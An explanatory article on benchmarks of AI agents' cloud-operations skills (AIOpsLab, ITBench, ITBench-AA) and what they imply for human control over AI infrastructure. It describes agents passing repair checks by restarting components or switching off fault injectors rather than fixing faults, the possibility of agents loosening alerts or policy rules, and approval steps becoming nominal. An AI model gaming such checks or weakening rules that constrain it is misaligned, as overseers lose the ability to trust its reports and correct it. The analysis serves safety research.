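# Benchmarks of AI agents' cloud and site-reliability skills as indicators of loss of control

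## How cloud services are run, and where people hold control

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running, including responding to alerts at night when one breaks. These services, such as a shop's checkout, a bank's payments or a chatbot, run on clusters, which are groups of computers that software manages as a single pool. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) that test whether AI agents can do parts of this work. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the output and choose the next command.

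Most of these benchmarks are meant to improve operations products. They may also bear on the AI safety question of whether people can keep directing, correcting and stopping AI systems, because those systems also run on clusters. This connection is an inference, and judging it requires some knowledge of what engineers do when a service fails.

### Containers and Kubernetes

A large online service usually consists of many small programs that call one another over a network. In an online shop, for example, one program handles the basket, another takes payment, and another sends the receipt. Engineers package each program in a container with what it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any machine. Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, starts, stops, connects and restarts those containers across a cluster of machines.

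Engineers give Kubernetes a desired state, such as ten copies of version 41 of the payment program, rather than a list of steps. As Kubernetes' *Overview* explains, a set of control processes then keeps moving the actual state towards the desired one. If a copy crashes, Kubernetes starts another without paging anyone. A fair amount of infrastructure work has therefore happened without people for years. This isn't a meaningful loss of control, because a person wrote the desired state and can change it.

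The automation has limits. Kubernetes' *Deployments* gives the example of an engineer who mistypes the name of a new software version. The new copy can't start, so Kubernetes halts the rollout and keeps the old copies serving users until someone rolls back to an earlier version. This fault is easy to catch because it appears immediately, but a release that starts normally and develops a problem an hour later can pass the same check.

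### One incident, from alert to closure

An incident is an event in which a service fails or degrades and someone must respond. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in service operations, describes an incident that starts with a new release of a payment program. The release stores objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout program retries the slow calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further, and customers abandon their orders.

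A team running a payment service might set a service-level objective, which is a target such as the share of payments that must finish within a given time. When the service misses the target, monitoring software pages the on-call engineer, who checks whether customers are affected and decides whether to declare a formal incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends declaring one if the fix needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved the problem. One person becomes incident commander and keeps a running document of what the responders know and have tried. Only the operations team may change the system. Google illustrates the reason for that rule with a fictional engineer, Malcolm, who deploys his own fix during an outage without telling anyone, causing the remaining servers to restart with his change and crash.

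Next she reads the telemetry, the data that a running system emits. It consists of metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they work) and traces (the path of a single request from program to program). At first, the flood of retries may make checkout look like the part of the system with the worst problem, although the trouble started in payments. Zhao and colleagues warn that telemetry can mislead in this way, and add that systems keep only a sample of traces, logs go missing, and clocks on different machines disagree. She then compares dates and finds that memory use in the payment program began to climb when the new release went out. She now has a diagnosis, meaning the root cause and the component at fault.

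Mitigation means changing the system so that the service recovers, whether or not anyone understands why it broke. Restarting the payment program would clear its memory and reduce the delays for a while, but the fault would remain. Rolling back the release would remove the cause. On Kubernetes this takes a one-line command, *kubectl rollout undo*, which has a documented dry-run option for trying it without making the change.

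The engineer still has work to do after her command finishes running. According to Zhao and colleagues, recovery is complete only once the service meets its objective again and the queues that built up downstream have returned to an acceptable state. Someone then has to close the incident. O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* records a fictional outage of a Shakespeare search engine after the discovery of a new sonnet. It lists the current commander and the exit criteria, the first of which is that the new sonnet has been added to the search index. After closure, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened and what to change. The survey divides this cycle into six stages: detecting the problem, triaging it (grouping the alerts and assigning an owner), localising it, diagnosing it, mitigating it and learning from it.

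Real incidents are messier. Google's *Incident Response* describes one in which customers in Europe could not create new clusters on Google's hosted version of Kubernetes. An alert paged an engineer in London at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel, but they had found neither the cause nor a way to mitigate the problem. At 9:56 they had a plausible cause, a corrupted software image that seemed to come from an outside supplier, Docker Hub. Engineers spent about an hour rebuilding software to fetch the image from elsewhere. When they were 90% done, they found that they had missed a second place that used the image, and they started again. Meanwhile, a colleague discovered that the corrupted copy had been in Google's own mirror all along. Staff deleted it at 11:59, and the errors were gone by 12:11. Forty-one people had appeared in the channel, and on-call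 engineers from six teams had taken part.

Google criticized its own staff for having no blunt remedy ready, such as steering customers away from the failing region, that would have eased the harm before anyone knew the cause. Another case in the same chapter shows the opposite weakness. A bug made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files about fifty times too often. Google says mitigations stopped the harm to users three times, but the team could prevent a recurrence only once it had found the bug. An engineer or an agent can be good at mitigating harm and poor at finding the cause, or the reverse, so a benchmark that combines the two skills into one score hides the difference.

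### How a test imitates an incident

The builders of a test have to know the right answer in advance to score an agent. They usually rely on fault injection, which means setting up a working service, deliberately breaking it in a known way, and giving it to the agent. For example, they might release the payment program with the leaking cache, or cut the connection between two programs. This lets them compare agents on the same failure. However, Zhao and colleagues point out in grading the evidence that success on injected faults doesn't establish how an agent behaves when failures arise on their own.

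A checker is the program or model that decides whether the agent's diagnosis or repair is correct. It can check a diagnosis by comparing it with the fault that the builders injected. Repairs are harder to check. In the payment incident, an agent that merely restarted the program would pass if the checker measured delays five minutes later, but fail if the checker waited until memory had had time to fill again. A repair score therefore depends partly on the checker, especially on how long it monitors the system and whether it tests for damage elsewhere.

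Tests also differ in whether the agent works on a running system. In a snapshot test, the agent gets recorded telemetry and has to work out what went wrong. The test is easy to repeat, and the recording can come from a real outage, but the agent can't try anything, so the test can measure diagnosis but not repair. In a live benchmark, the agent works on a running system that it can change. Each action alters the evidence for the next one. For example, a restart resets the memory graph, and a bad guess may take down a second program. Live benchmarks are much closer to the job, but their failures are usually injected, and so are often less realistic than those recorded in real outages.

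### What "loss of control" means

The most official definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It lists three conditions: the systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity to do so.

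This is the active form, in which AI systems work against oversight. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for decisions so heavily that they gradually lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as reasons for such delegation. Infrastructure work seems at least as exposed to the passive form as to the active one, because an engineer can stop reading what she approves without anyone deceiving her.

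Scholars disagree on how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether the loss has to be irreversible. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control covers human extinction. They also worry that a vague definition will lead people to raise false alarms about events that fall well short of loss of control.

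In what follows, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. This is broader than the official definition, which requires that control be nearly impossible to regain. It is closer to the description in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* of developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It still excludes ordinary mishaps that people can correct, such as when an agent botches a rollback and an engineer reverses it ten minutes later.

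### Where people hold control

A human chokepoint is a step in running infrastructure that cannot proceed unless a person approves it or does it. Organisations differ in where they put such steps, but four of them matter most here:

1. Granting credentials. Before an engineer or an agent can read a log or roll back a release, somebody has to issue the password, token or key. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions that its task requires. They also warn that a much more capable system might one day manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.
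2. Approving changes. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe an agent in nearly the position of the engineer above, facing slow responses after a routine release. The agent may read telemetry and propose a rollback, but any change has to pass policy checks and then a trial on a small part of the service, with rules for reversing it. Software can do much of that gatekeeping. It becomes a human chokepoint when a person has to say yes.
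3. Deciding that an incident is over. Whoever closes the incident decides when people stop looking, and a wrong decision leaves a fault running with nobody assigned to it.
4. Shutting a system down. Zhao and colleagues count a kill switch among the minimum safeguards for an agent with the authority (a separate matter from the ability) to make some changes without asking each time.

Any of these steps can become a nominal chokepoint, which is a human chokepoint that still exists on paper but where the person can no longer judge, refuse or take over in practice. The term and definition are this reference's own, but they resemble the account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), in which being in control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. If any of the three is missing, the chokepoint is nominal.

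Suppose an agent diagnoses the payment incident and asks the on-call engineer to approve the rollback. She checks the memory graph and sees that memory use began climbing with the release. She remembers that the same release fixed a security hole, so she refuses, asks for a patch, and restarts the program by hand every hour until the patch is ready. Her approval is an effective chokepoint. Suppose that two years later the agent sends forty requests a night, each with a summary it wrote. Nobody on the team, including the engineer, has diagnosed a failure on their own since the agent arrived, and refusing would mean leaving the service down. She approves all forty. The written procedure is still the same, and the agent can't roll anything back until the on-call engineer approves.

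The concern about lost skill is plausible. Google observes that proficiency in managing incidents "atrophies quickly when it's not in constant use", and it was describing engineers who had no agents to rely on. But human control over infrastructure was already partial. Google presents its cluster outage as a case in which no single person could grasp all the details of the system, and a large group of specialists took hours to find one bad file. The test is therefore whether the people at a chokepoint can do less than they could before agents arrived.

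This matters for AI safety because AI systems run on clusters that people operate. If those people stop repairing the machines, issuing the credentials and approving the changes, the AI systems eventually stop working, which limits what they can do unsupervised. If agents become able to operate the clusters themselves, this limit may weaken, even while every approval step is still in place. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that an AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying out the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

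## AIOpsLab: Microsoft's test of the four stages of incident response

AIOpsLab is a live benchmark in which an AI agent has to detect, locate, explain or repair a fault in a small cloud service. Microsoft Research developed it, and its authors published the paper describing it in January 2025. (AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations.)

According to *AIOpsLab*, Microsoft's announcement of the project, earlier researchers had tested their agents on private company data or on their own benchmarks. They also disagreed about what to measure, so nobody could compare one agent with another. Microsoft wanted a shared test that developers could also use to improve their agents, including those built on its Azure platform.

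The team's first idea was to replay past outages from a database of incidents. Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) label this idea "does not work" in *AIOpsLab*, their conference presentation of the benchmark. Incident data is usually proprietary, and user traffic and software keep changing. The team chose fault injection instead.

### How a task runs

AIOpsLab sets up a working application on Kubernetes, such as a social network or a hotel-booking site. A workload generator then simulates user traffic, and a fault generator introduces a fault. Chen and colleagues distinguish symptomatic faults, which reproduce the signs of a failure, such as dropped network traffic, from functional faults, which reproduce a cause, such as a wrong setting in the application.

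Each fault yields up to four types of task. In detection, the agent decides whether anything is wrong. In localization, it names the component where the problem started. In root-cause analysis, it identifies the type of fault, and in mitigation, it repairs the system. Localization and root-cause analysis together make up diagnosis.

A program called the orchestrator stands between the agent and the application. It gives the agent a description of the problem, the required answer format, and a list of permitted commands. The agent then sends one command at a time, and the orchestrator runs each one and returns the output, until the agent submits an answer or reaches the step limit, which is ten in Microsoft's sample code.

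Microsoft published part of one diagnosis run on the social network. The agent first requests the logs of the program that composes posts. The logs show that this program tried to reach another program, user-service, at port 9090 (a numbered entry point for network traffic) and received the error "Connection refused". The agent notes that user-service is running and suggests that the cause may be a network problem or a mistake in the settings that programs use to find one another.

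The published excerpt ends there. If the injected fault were a wrong port number in the Kubernetes settings, the agent would compare that number with the port on which user-service listens, notice the mismatch, and submit its answer. AIOpsLab stores an expected solution with every task, and an evaluator compares the agent's answer with it. For localization the expected answer would be user-service, and for root-cause analysis it would be the category of fault. For mitigation, the agent would have to correct the port number, and its score would depend on whether the application worked again rather than on a matching answer.

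### The first results

The AIOpsLab team first tested agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* gives these scores, in percent:

| Agent | Detection | Localization | Root cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH (GPT-4) | 100 | 46 | 36 | 55 |
| ReAct (GPT-4) | 77 | 54 | 45 | 36 |
| GPT-4 with a shell | 69 | 62 | 41 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 with a shell | 23 | 31 | 9 | 0 |

ReAct is a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. FLASH is another design, and the last two rows are for models given little more than a command line. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are too old to judge what agents can do now. The choice of design mattered, since with the same model, FLASH repaired twice as many faults as the plain command-line agent.

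The leaderboard has since gained other entries. A GPT-4 agent called OpsAgent leads it with a listed average of 78.75%, although its four scores average 77.5%. The original percentages imply 13 localization tasks, and one attempt at each couldn't produce OpsAgent's localization score of 60%. The entries may therefore cover different tasks or different numbers of attempts.

### How many tasks there are

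Sources put the size of AIOpsLab at between 48 and 100 tasks. The original scores are consistent with a set of 48, with 13 tasks each for detection and localization and 11 each for root-cause analysis and mitigation. The project then grew. Chen and colleagues mentioned 100 problems in 2025, while Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, counted 88 and excluded two that the project had deprecated. The remaining 86 were 32 detection, 28 localization, 13 root-cause and 13 mitigation tasks across three applications, the third of which is an online astronomy shop.

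Yang and colleagues' 86 tasks come from only 26 types of fault, so the numbers above are not counts of different incidents. Twelve of the tasks involve a wrong port number, and an agent that handles this fault well can gain up to 14 percentage points from it.

The mix of tasks also favours agents that raise the alarm. Judging by the task names Yang and colleagues list, only three of the 32 detection tasks contain no fault. An agent that reported an incident every time, without looking at anything, would get 29 of the 32 right and score 34% on the benchmark as a whole, but on a real team it would page engineers even when nothing was wrong.

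### Results from 2026

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, using AIOpsLab's own reference agent. They also ran a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, in two more elaborate harnesses: STRATUS, an existing system, and AOI, which they built themselves. Converted from percentages, the numbers of tasks solved in a single run were:

| Model and harness | Detection (of 32) | Localization (of 28) | Root cause (of 13) | Mitigation (of 13) | All (of 86) |
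|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reference agent | 22 | 15 | 2 | 10 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 25 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 29 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 50 |

Sonnet 4.5 repaired 10 of 13 faults but identified the root cause in only 2 of 13 cases. Yang and colleagues infer that it recognises common remedies, such as restarting a program or rolling back a release, but is much weaker at working out causes. This is plausible, although flaws in how root causes were scored may also have contributed, as the next part explains. Sonnet 4.5 did worse at detection than the agent that always raises the alarm.

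STRATUS divides the work among specialised modules for detection, diagnosis and mitigation. It can also undo a failed repair and try another. Undoing matters because a wrong repair can take down a healthy program, and then even the right fix may not restore the service until somebody restarts that program. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone. Yang and colleagues, who built a rival system, report that STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early, corrupting the state of the system and causing further failures. If they are right, undoing and retrying did not prevent all of the damage.

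AOI restricts each part of the agent more tightly. One part plans the investigation but can't run commands on the cluster. A second can only read from the cluster, and a third can change it using commands that match a list of 47 approved patterns. Yang and colleagues argue that these restrictions improve performance because the agent has to gather evidence before it acts. Their comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since AOI also manages its memory differently from STRATUS, but it does suggest that an operator can limit an agent's authority without making it less capable. However, software enforces all of these limits, and no person approves any step.

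AOI's headline result is that, using the small open model Qwen3-14B, it solved 66.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts. Its average over single attempts was 38.6%, barely above the score for always raising the alarm. The five attempts are independent because each starts with a fresh copy of the broken system. In a real outage, a second attempt would start with the system as the first attempt left it.

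Yang and colleagues think engineers could learn when to rely on such an agent, since every version of AOI they tried failed the same 29 of the 86 tasks, and operators could send incidents of those types to a person. They also take it as a sign of stability that the Qwen version solved exactly 3 of the 13 mitigation tasks in each repeated run. But it solved 6 of the 13 at least once, so the tasks it solved must have changed from run to run. An engineer who saw it fix a fault once couldn't count on it to fix the same fault again.

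Yang and colleagues also trained the planning part of AOI and report that it then beat Sonnet 4.5, by 42.9% to 41.3%, on 63 tasks not used in training. The comparison is unfair to Sonnet because it had solved all 23 of the tasks used for training, while all 37 that it had failed stayed in the test set.

In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) used AIOpsLab to study how agents perform when their tools return misleading results. They altered the tools for reading logs and metrics to return nothing, with no error message. An agent might reasonably take an empty log to mean that nothing is wrong. With one tool broken this way, the scores of a ReAct agent running the open model gpt-oss:120b fell from 50.0% to 40.0% on detection and from 22.2% to 11.1% on localization.

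The researchers' own system, RIVA, must check each system property with at least two different tools before drawing a conclusion. With a broken tool, it averaged 50.0%, against 27.3% for the ReAct agent. With working tools, RIVA averaged 43.8% and the ReAct agent 28.0%. A broken tool is unlikely to have helped RIVA, so its higher average in that condition probably reflects chance or a different mix of tasks. RIVA's lead over the ReAct agent is larger than that difference and appears in both conditions.

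Stronger models than any of these have since come out, so today's agents may do better in AIOpsLab than the 2026 results show.

### Criticism from SREGym's authors

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) describe several weaknesses in AIOpsLab in *SREGym*, their paper on a newer live benchmark. They know AIOpsLab well because its first author, Yinfang Chen, is also an author of *SREGym*. Chen and Clark also both worked on STRATUS.

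They object to splitting one incident into four separately scored tasks. In real work, an engineer's early findings and actions affect everything that follows, so if she blames the wrong program, she will probably repair the wrong program. In AIOpsLab, an agent can fail the localization task for a fault and begin the mitigation task without carrying over its mistake. We therefore can't infer from Sonnet's 10 repairs out of 13 how often it would get from the first alert to a working service.

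Clark and colleagues criticize AIOpsLab for requiring a diagnosis to match fixed text labels. The labels can be ambiguous or overlap, and Clark and colleagues say that agents often failed because they had worded a correct answer differently. This is a second possible explanation for Sonnet's poor root-cause score. With 13 tasks, a few such rejections would lower the score considerably, and the published totals don't show how many there were.

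Clark and colleagues also want to avoid what they call "brittle coupling of agent and benchmark". In AIOpsLab, an agent has to wait for the orchestrator to request each action and then answer with a single valid command. Microsoft's claim that AIOpsLab places no restrictions on how developers build an agent is therefore true only of the agent's internal workings. Coding agents such as Claude Code have their own loop for choosing and running commands. To test one in AIOpsLab, a developer has to fit it into the orchestrator's loop, and the score may then understate what the product can do.

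Clark and colleagues point out that some benchmarks create symptoms with a fault-injection tool that keeps running, so the only way to end the symptoms is to stop the tool. AIOpsLab's symptomatic faults, such as network loss, look vulnerable to this problem. If the injector is visible on the cluster, an agent can pass by finding it and switching it off. That is reasonable in the test, but a real outage has no injector to switch off.

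They add that AIOpsLab mostly injects one fault at a time into an otherwise quiet system, and mostly into the application itself, whereas real failures also begin in operating systems and hardware. This makes the tests easier than real incident response, but label matching and the fixed loop lower scores, so it is hard to say whether AIOpsLab overstates or understates an agent's ability overall.

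Some of AIOpsLab's flaws could be fixed, because developers can add their own applications, faults and evaluation methods. They could replace the text labels, for example, without rebuilding the rest. SREGym, by Chen and his co-authors, addresses more of the flaws by scoring the whole incident and letting agents use their own loops.

### How much judgment the task description supplies

The on-call engineer in the payment incident had to decide whether there was an incident and how serious it was before she looked for a cause. AIOpsLab's task descriptions leave the agent little of this to decide. In the localization, root-cause and mitigation tasks, the agent can assume that something is wrong. It has to decide whether there is an incident only in the detection tasks, where the correct answer is nearly always "yes". The descriptions also specify the answer format and the commands the agent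 may use.

The incidents are also small. Chen and colleagues report that a FLASH run took about 100 seconds on average, while Google's engineers spent hours on their corrupted image and brought in six teams. The agent in AIOpsLab never has to persuade another team to act, or decide whether to roll back a change when doing so would reopen a security hole.

The benchmark also contains little of the human control that this reference is concerned with. The builders grant access in advance, and the orchestrator carries out any valid command without asking a person. The agent chooses when to submit, but the evaluator determines whether the repair worked. A high score would show that an agent can do technical work for which an organisation might otherwise need an engineer, but not whether an engineer asked to approve that work could still judge it.

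The gap between repair and diagnosis suggests one way her approval could lose its value. If an agent's repairs usually work but its explanations are usually wrong, reading the explanations won't help her pick out the bad repairs, and she may learn from experience to approve the agent's repairs anyway. To do better, she would have to examine the telemetry herself. Abuzakuk and colleagues' experiment gives her a reason to, because an agent that receives an empty log may report that it found no errors.

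## ITBench and ITBench-AA: IBM's tests of reliability, compliance and cost work

AIOpsLab tests only whether agents can keep a service running. ITBench, which IBM developed with the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, also tests whether they can write security rules for a cluster and control its costs. In May 2026, IBM and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched ITBench-AA, in which newer models diagnose recorded outages.

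### Three jobs

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from three jobs. Site reliability engineers diagnose and repair incidents, compliance staff check that systems follow security rules, and cost managers look for waste in the cloud bill, which the industry calls FinOps. The first version, from February 2025, has 42 scenarios for reliability, 50 for compliance and 2 for cost.

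The team studied 105 incidents in IBM's own online products and recreated some of the patterns as reliability scenarios, leaving out those too complicated to reproduce. The scenarios run on live Kubernetes clusters with applications such as the astronomy shop that AIOpsLab also uses. ITBench injects a fault, waits until the monitoring software raises the expected alert, and then gives the agent its credentials. The agent therefore never has to work out whether something is wrong, though it may have to decide which alert to deal with first, because some scenarios contain several faults.

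One of the real incidents began when staff who were retiring old resources to save money deleted some by accident. A machine in the cluster failed, part of a search database's data became unavailable, then the database itself failed, and the service's error rate went over its limit. The on-call engineers saw the error rate first and had to work backwards from it.

ITBench stores a chain like this for every reliability scenario and uses it to score diagnoses in two ways. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that fully succeed, and a diagnosis succeeds only if the agent names the true cause. The other method gives partial credit between 0 and 1, using a map of how the parts of the system are connected. It separately scores the suspected cause and the agent's account of how the failure spread. An agent that blamed the database in the incident above would fail on pass@1, but it would have found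 part of the chain, which could give an engineer a place to start.

### The 2025 results

Jha and colleagues tested models from 2024. The best of them on the reliability scenarios was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 13.81% for diagnosis and 11.43% for mitigation. Its partial-credit scores were 0.39 for the cause and 0.34 for the chain, so some of its wrong answers pointed to the right part of the system. These results are now history, but two sets of headline figures are in circulation. One comes from the February paper, and the other from the version that Jha and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025:

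| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 94 | 102 |
| Reliability | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Compliance | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Cost | 0% | 25.8% |

The February and July headline figures for reliability work measure different tasks, so the change between them doesn't mean the agents got worse. The February paper's headline figure was its diagnosis score. The slides for the conference talk, also titled *ITBench*, label the 11.4% as failure mitigation, and it matches GPT-4o's repair score in the February paper. The cost figure rose because the scenarios changed. The February version had only two cost scenarios, and no model fixed either. The later cost figure also leaves out the task of spotting unusual spending, on which agents had an F1 score of 0.35 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1).

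Half of the 42 reliability scenarios gave the agent traces. GPT-4o did much worse in the other half, where it repaired the fault in only 2.86% of runs. Its overall rate was 11.43%, so its rate with traces must have been 20%. The paper compares the 2.86% with the overall rate, which understates the drop. Jha and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of applications have tracing switched on, so GPT-4o did worse under the conditions that are more common in practice.

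It was also inconsistent across repeated runs of the same fault, diagnosing one scenario in 6 of 10 runs and another in 1 of 10. No model repaired any of the hard scenarios in any run.

### Writing rules for other operators

The compliance tasks have had less attention than the outage tasks, but they may matter more for human control. They start from recommendations by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes secure settings for common software. One recommendation is to minimise the number of containers that share the network of the machine they run on. A container normally has its own network, but one that shares the machine's network may be able to reach services meant only for the machine itself.

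The agent gets this recommendation as a sentence and must turn it into something a computer can check. In the easiest type of scenario, it writes a rule for Kyverno, a program that checks Kubernetes settings against a list of policies. According to slides posted by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the agent must then deploy the rule and run the check. ITBench introduces wrong settings at random, so a good rule must flag the clusters that break the recommendation and pass those that follow it.

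GPT-4o succeeded in about 40% of runs on this type. It succeeded in 18% when it had to update existing Kyverno rules and in 8% when the rules concerned Linux servers.

Once in force, a rule like this can apply to every engineer and agent that deploys software on the cluster. Bilal and colleagues describe a setup in which an agent's proposed changes must pass policy checks before they take effect, and the ITBench compliance agent writes such checks. If an organisation uses agents both to propose repairs and to write the checks, the engineer who approves repairs may see only the requests that an agent's rules let through. Mistakes in a rule are also harder to notice than mistakes in a repair. A botched repair usually sets off an alert, but a rule that fails to match the containers it should catch reports that everything complies.

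In one of the two original cost scenarios, a spending alert keeps going off because its threshold is set too low, and the correct fix is to change the alert. This raises a related problem, because an agent with permission to change the alert could also silence a valid one. ITBench tests only whether agents can do such work competently. It has no scenario in which an agent would gain by loosening a rule that constrains it.

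### Passing by restarting

ITBench counts a repair as successful if the alert clears. By one count, an agent can pass 8 of 18 mitigation problems by restarting components until the alert clears.

An agent that restarted the leaking payment program would therefore pass with the leak still there. A script that restarted everything in turn, without diagnosing the fault, would score 44% on those 18 problems, nearly four times GPT-4o's repair score on the 2025 scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems may not be the same, but it means that a large rise in an ITBench repair score could come just from agents learning to restart programs.

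A restart is often a sensible first step, and Google's engineers lacked such a blunt remedy in their cluster outage. A pass is therefore evidence that the agent can relieve the symptoms, which has some value to customers, but it is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault or that the fault is gone. The person closing the incident has the same difficulty judging the fix, because a cleared alert is one of the first things she would look for.

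### ITBench-AA

ITBench-AA leaves out the repairs. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes 59 tasks, 40 public and 19 private. Each contains a snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, with its alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the application. The agent can search the files through a command line for up to 100 turns, then must submit a structured list of the components that caused the incident. Every model attempts each task three times in the same harness, Stirrup (the software that gives the model tools and a loop of actions).

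In one of the public tasks, customers can't use the front end of a shop. The agent gets the time of the incident from the alerts and uses traces and logs to narrow the problem to front-end traffic. It then reads the Kubernetes settings and finds a network policy that blocks the front end. An agent that submits only this policy scores 1. If it adds one component that isn't a cause, it scores 0.5, and if it leaves the policy out, it scores 0 regardless of what else it lists. In tasks with several causes, it has to name all of them to score anything. The policy's name, "frontend-block-all-ports", makes this fault easier to identify than misconfigurations usually are.

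At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 46% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Scores have risen modestly since then. In the newest figures from Artificial Analysis' running leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 12.9 turns per task, the fewest of any model, but isn't among the top three.

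Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), the joint launch post, explains that models that investigate longer tend to add symptoms to their answers or name the software that injected the fault.

Naming a symptom is a real mistake, but the injection software did cause the outage. An agent that names it has traced the failure one step further back than the benchmark requires, and its score may fall from 1 to 0.5 as a result. A real outage would involve no such software. Some of the gap between the brief models and the thorough ones may therefore come from how IBM made the incidents, and the published figures don't show how much.

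### How much depends on the harness

Artificial Analysis uses one harness for all models so that the comparison between them is fair. The scores then show what a model can do in Stirrup, which may be a good deal less than it can do in a harness that somebody has adapted to the job. In Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, a team at the software company ServiceNow measured the difference on the 40 public tasks. They left the models alone and had a coding agent study failed runs and propose changes to Stirrup, one at a time. They kept a change only if it improved the results. Four changes survived:

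| Model | Original Stirrup | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The coding agent worked only with GPT-5.4, but its four changes also helped the other models. GPT-5.4 improved by 31.7 percentage points on tasks not used in the search, so the new harness hadn't just stored the answers. It may still be tailored to this benchmark, since all 40 tasks come from the same demonstration shop. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the gains across their three benchmarks partly to "environment conventions", the unwritten rules of a particular system. An agent that has learned what IBM counts as a cause will score higher here without being any better at diagnosing faults in other organizations' systems.

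A real operator would also adapt the software around its model, though, and its systems have unwritten rules too. This is the main problem with using the leaderboard's scores as a warning. After a few changes to that software, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, scored far above today's leader, though only on the public tasks. A reader who saw "below 50%" in May 2026 could easily have concluded that agents were years away from reliable diagnosis.

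### What failed runs look like

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, reviewed 310 recorded runs, both failed and successful, on ITBench's reliability tasks. They labelled each run using a list of 14 ways agents go wrong, such as repeating a step, forgetting earlier messages, or stopping too soon.

The runs came from three models. On average, Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the true causes, Kimi K2 28.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%. Gemini's figure looks high compared with the ITBench-AA scores partly because Sebin and colleagues didn't penalise extra answers. Each agent could name at most three to five suspects, and the researchers say engineers would rather have a short list that contains the cause than an exact answer that might miss it.

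Failed runs by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, had 5.3 different kinds of error on average, compared with 2.6 for Gemini. In 24% of its runs, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation, including the alerts it was supposed to be investigating. Kimi K2, another weaker model, worked out the right next step and then ran some other command in 92% of its failures. When Gemini failed, it had typically followed the evidence sensibly and settled on an answer, but stopped without checking it properly. Faulty checks of this kind were 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones.

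Sebin and colleagues consider this good news, since a developer can fix one isolated weakness more easily than five tangled ones. It's less good for the engineer who has to approve the agent's proposals. She can see that something is wrong when an agent loops or forgets the alert. But a run that is coherent until its last step looks much like a successful one, and to find the error she has to notice a check that the agent didn't make. If stronger models generally fail in this way, reviewing their work will get harder as they improve, even while the number of errors falls, but three models are too few to establish that they do. The post is also inconsistent, listing faulty checking as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

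The Kimi result also shows why an engineer who approves an agent's actions needs to see the command itself. If she reads only the plan, she may approve something sensible and the agent may then run a different command.

The researchers advise developers, "Never let the LLM grade its own homework." They suggest that an agent shouldn't be able to finish until an outside tool confirms the result, for example by showing that the alert has cleared. This would be an improvement for diagnosis, but for repairs it would bring back the restart problem, because an agent that can't stop until the alert clears has an incentive to restart things until it does.

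### Right answers without the evidence

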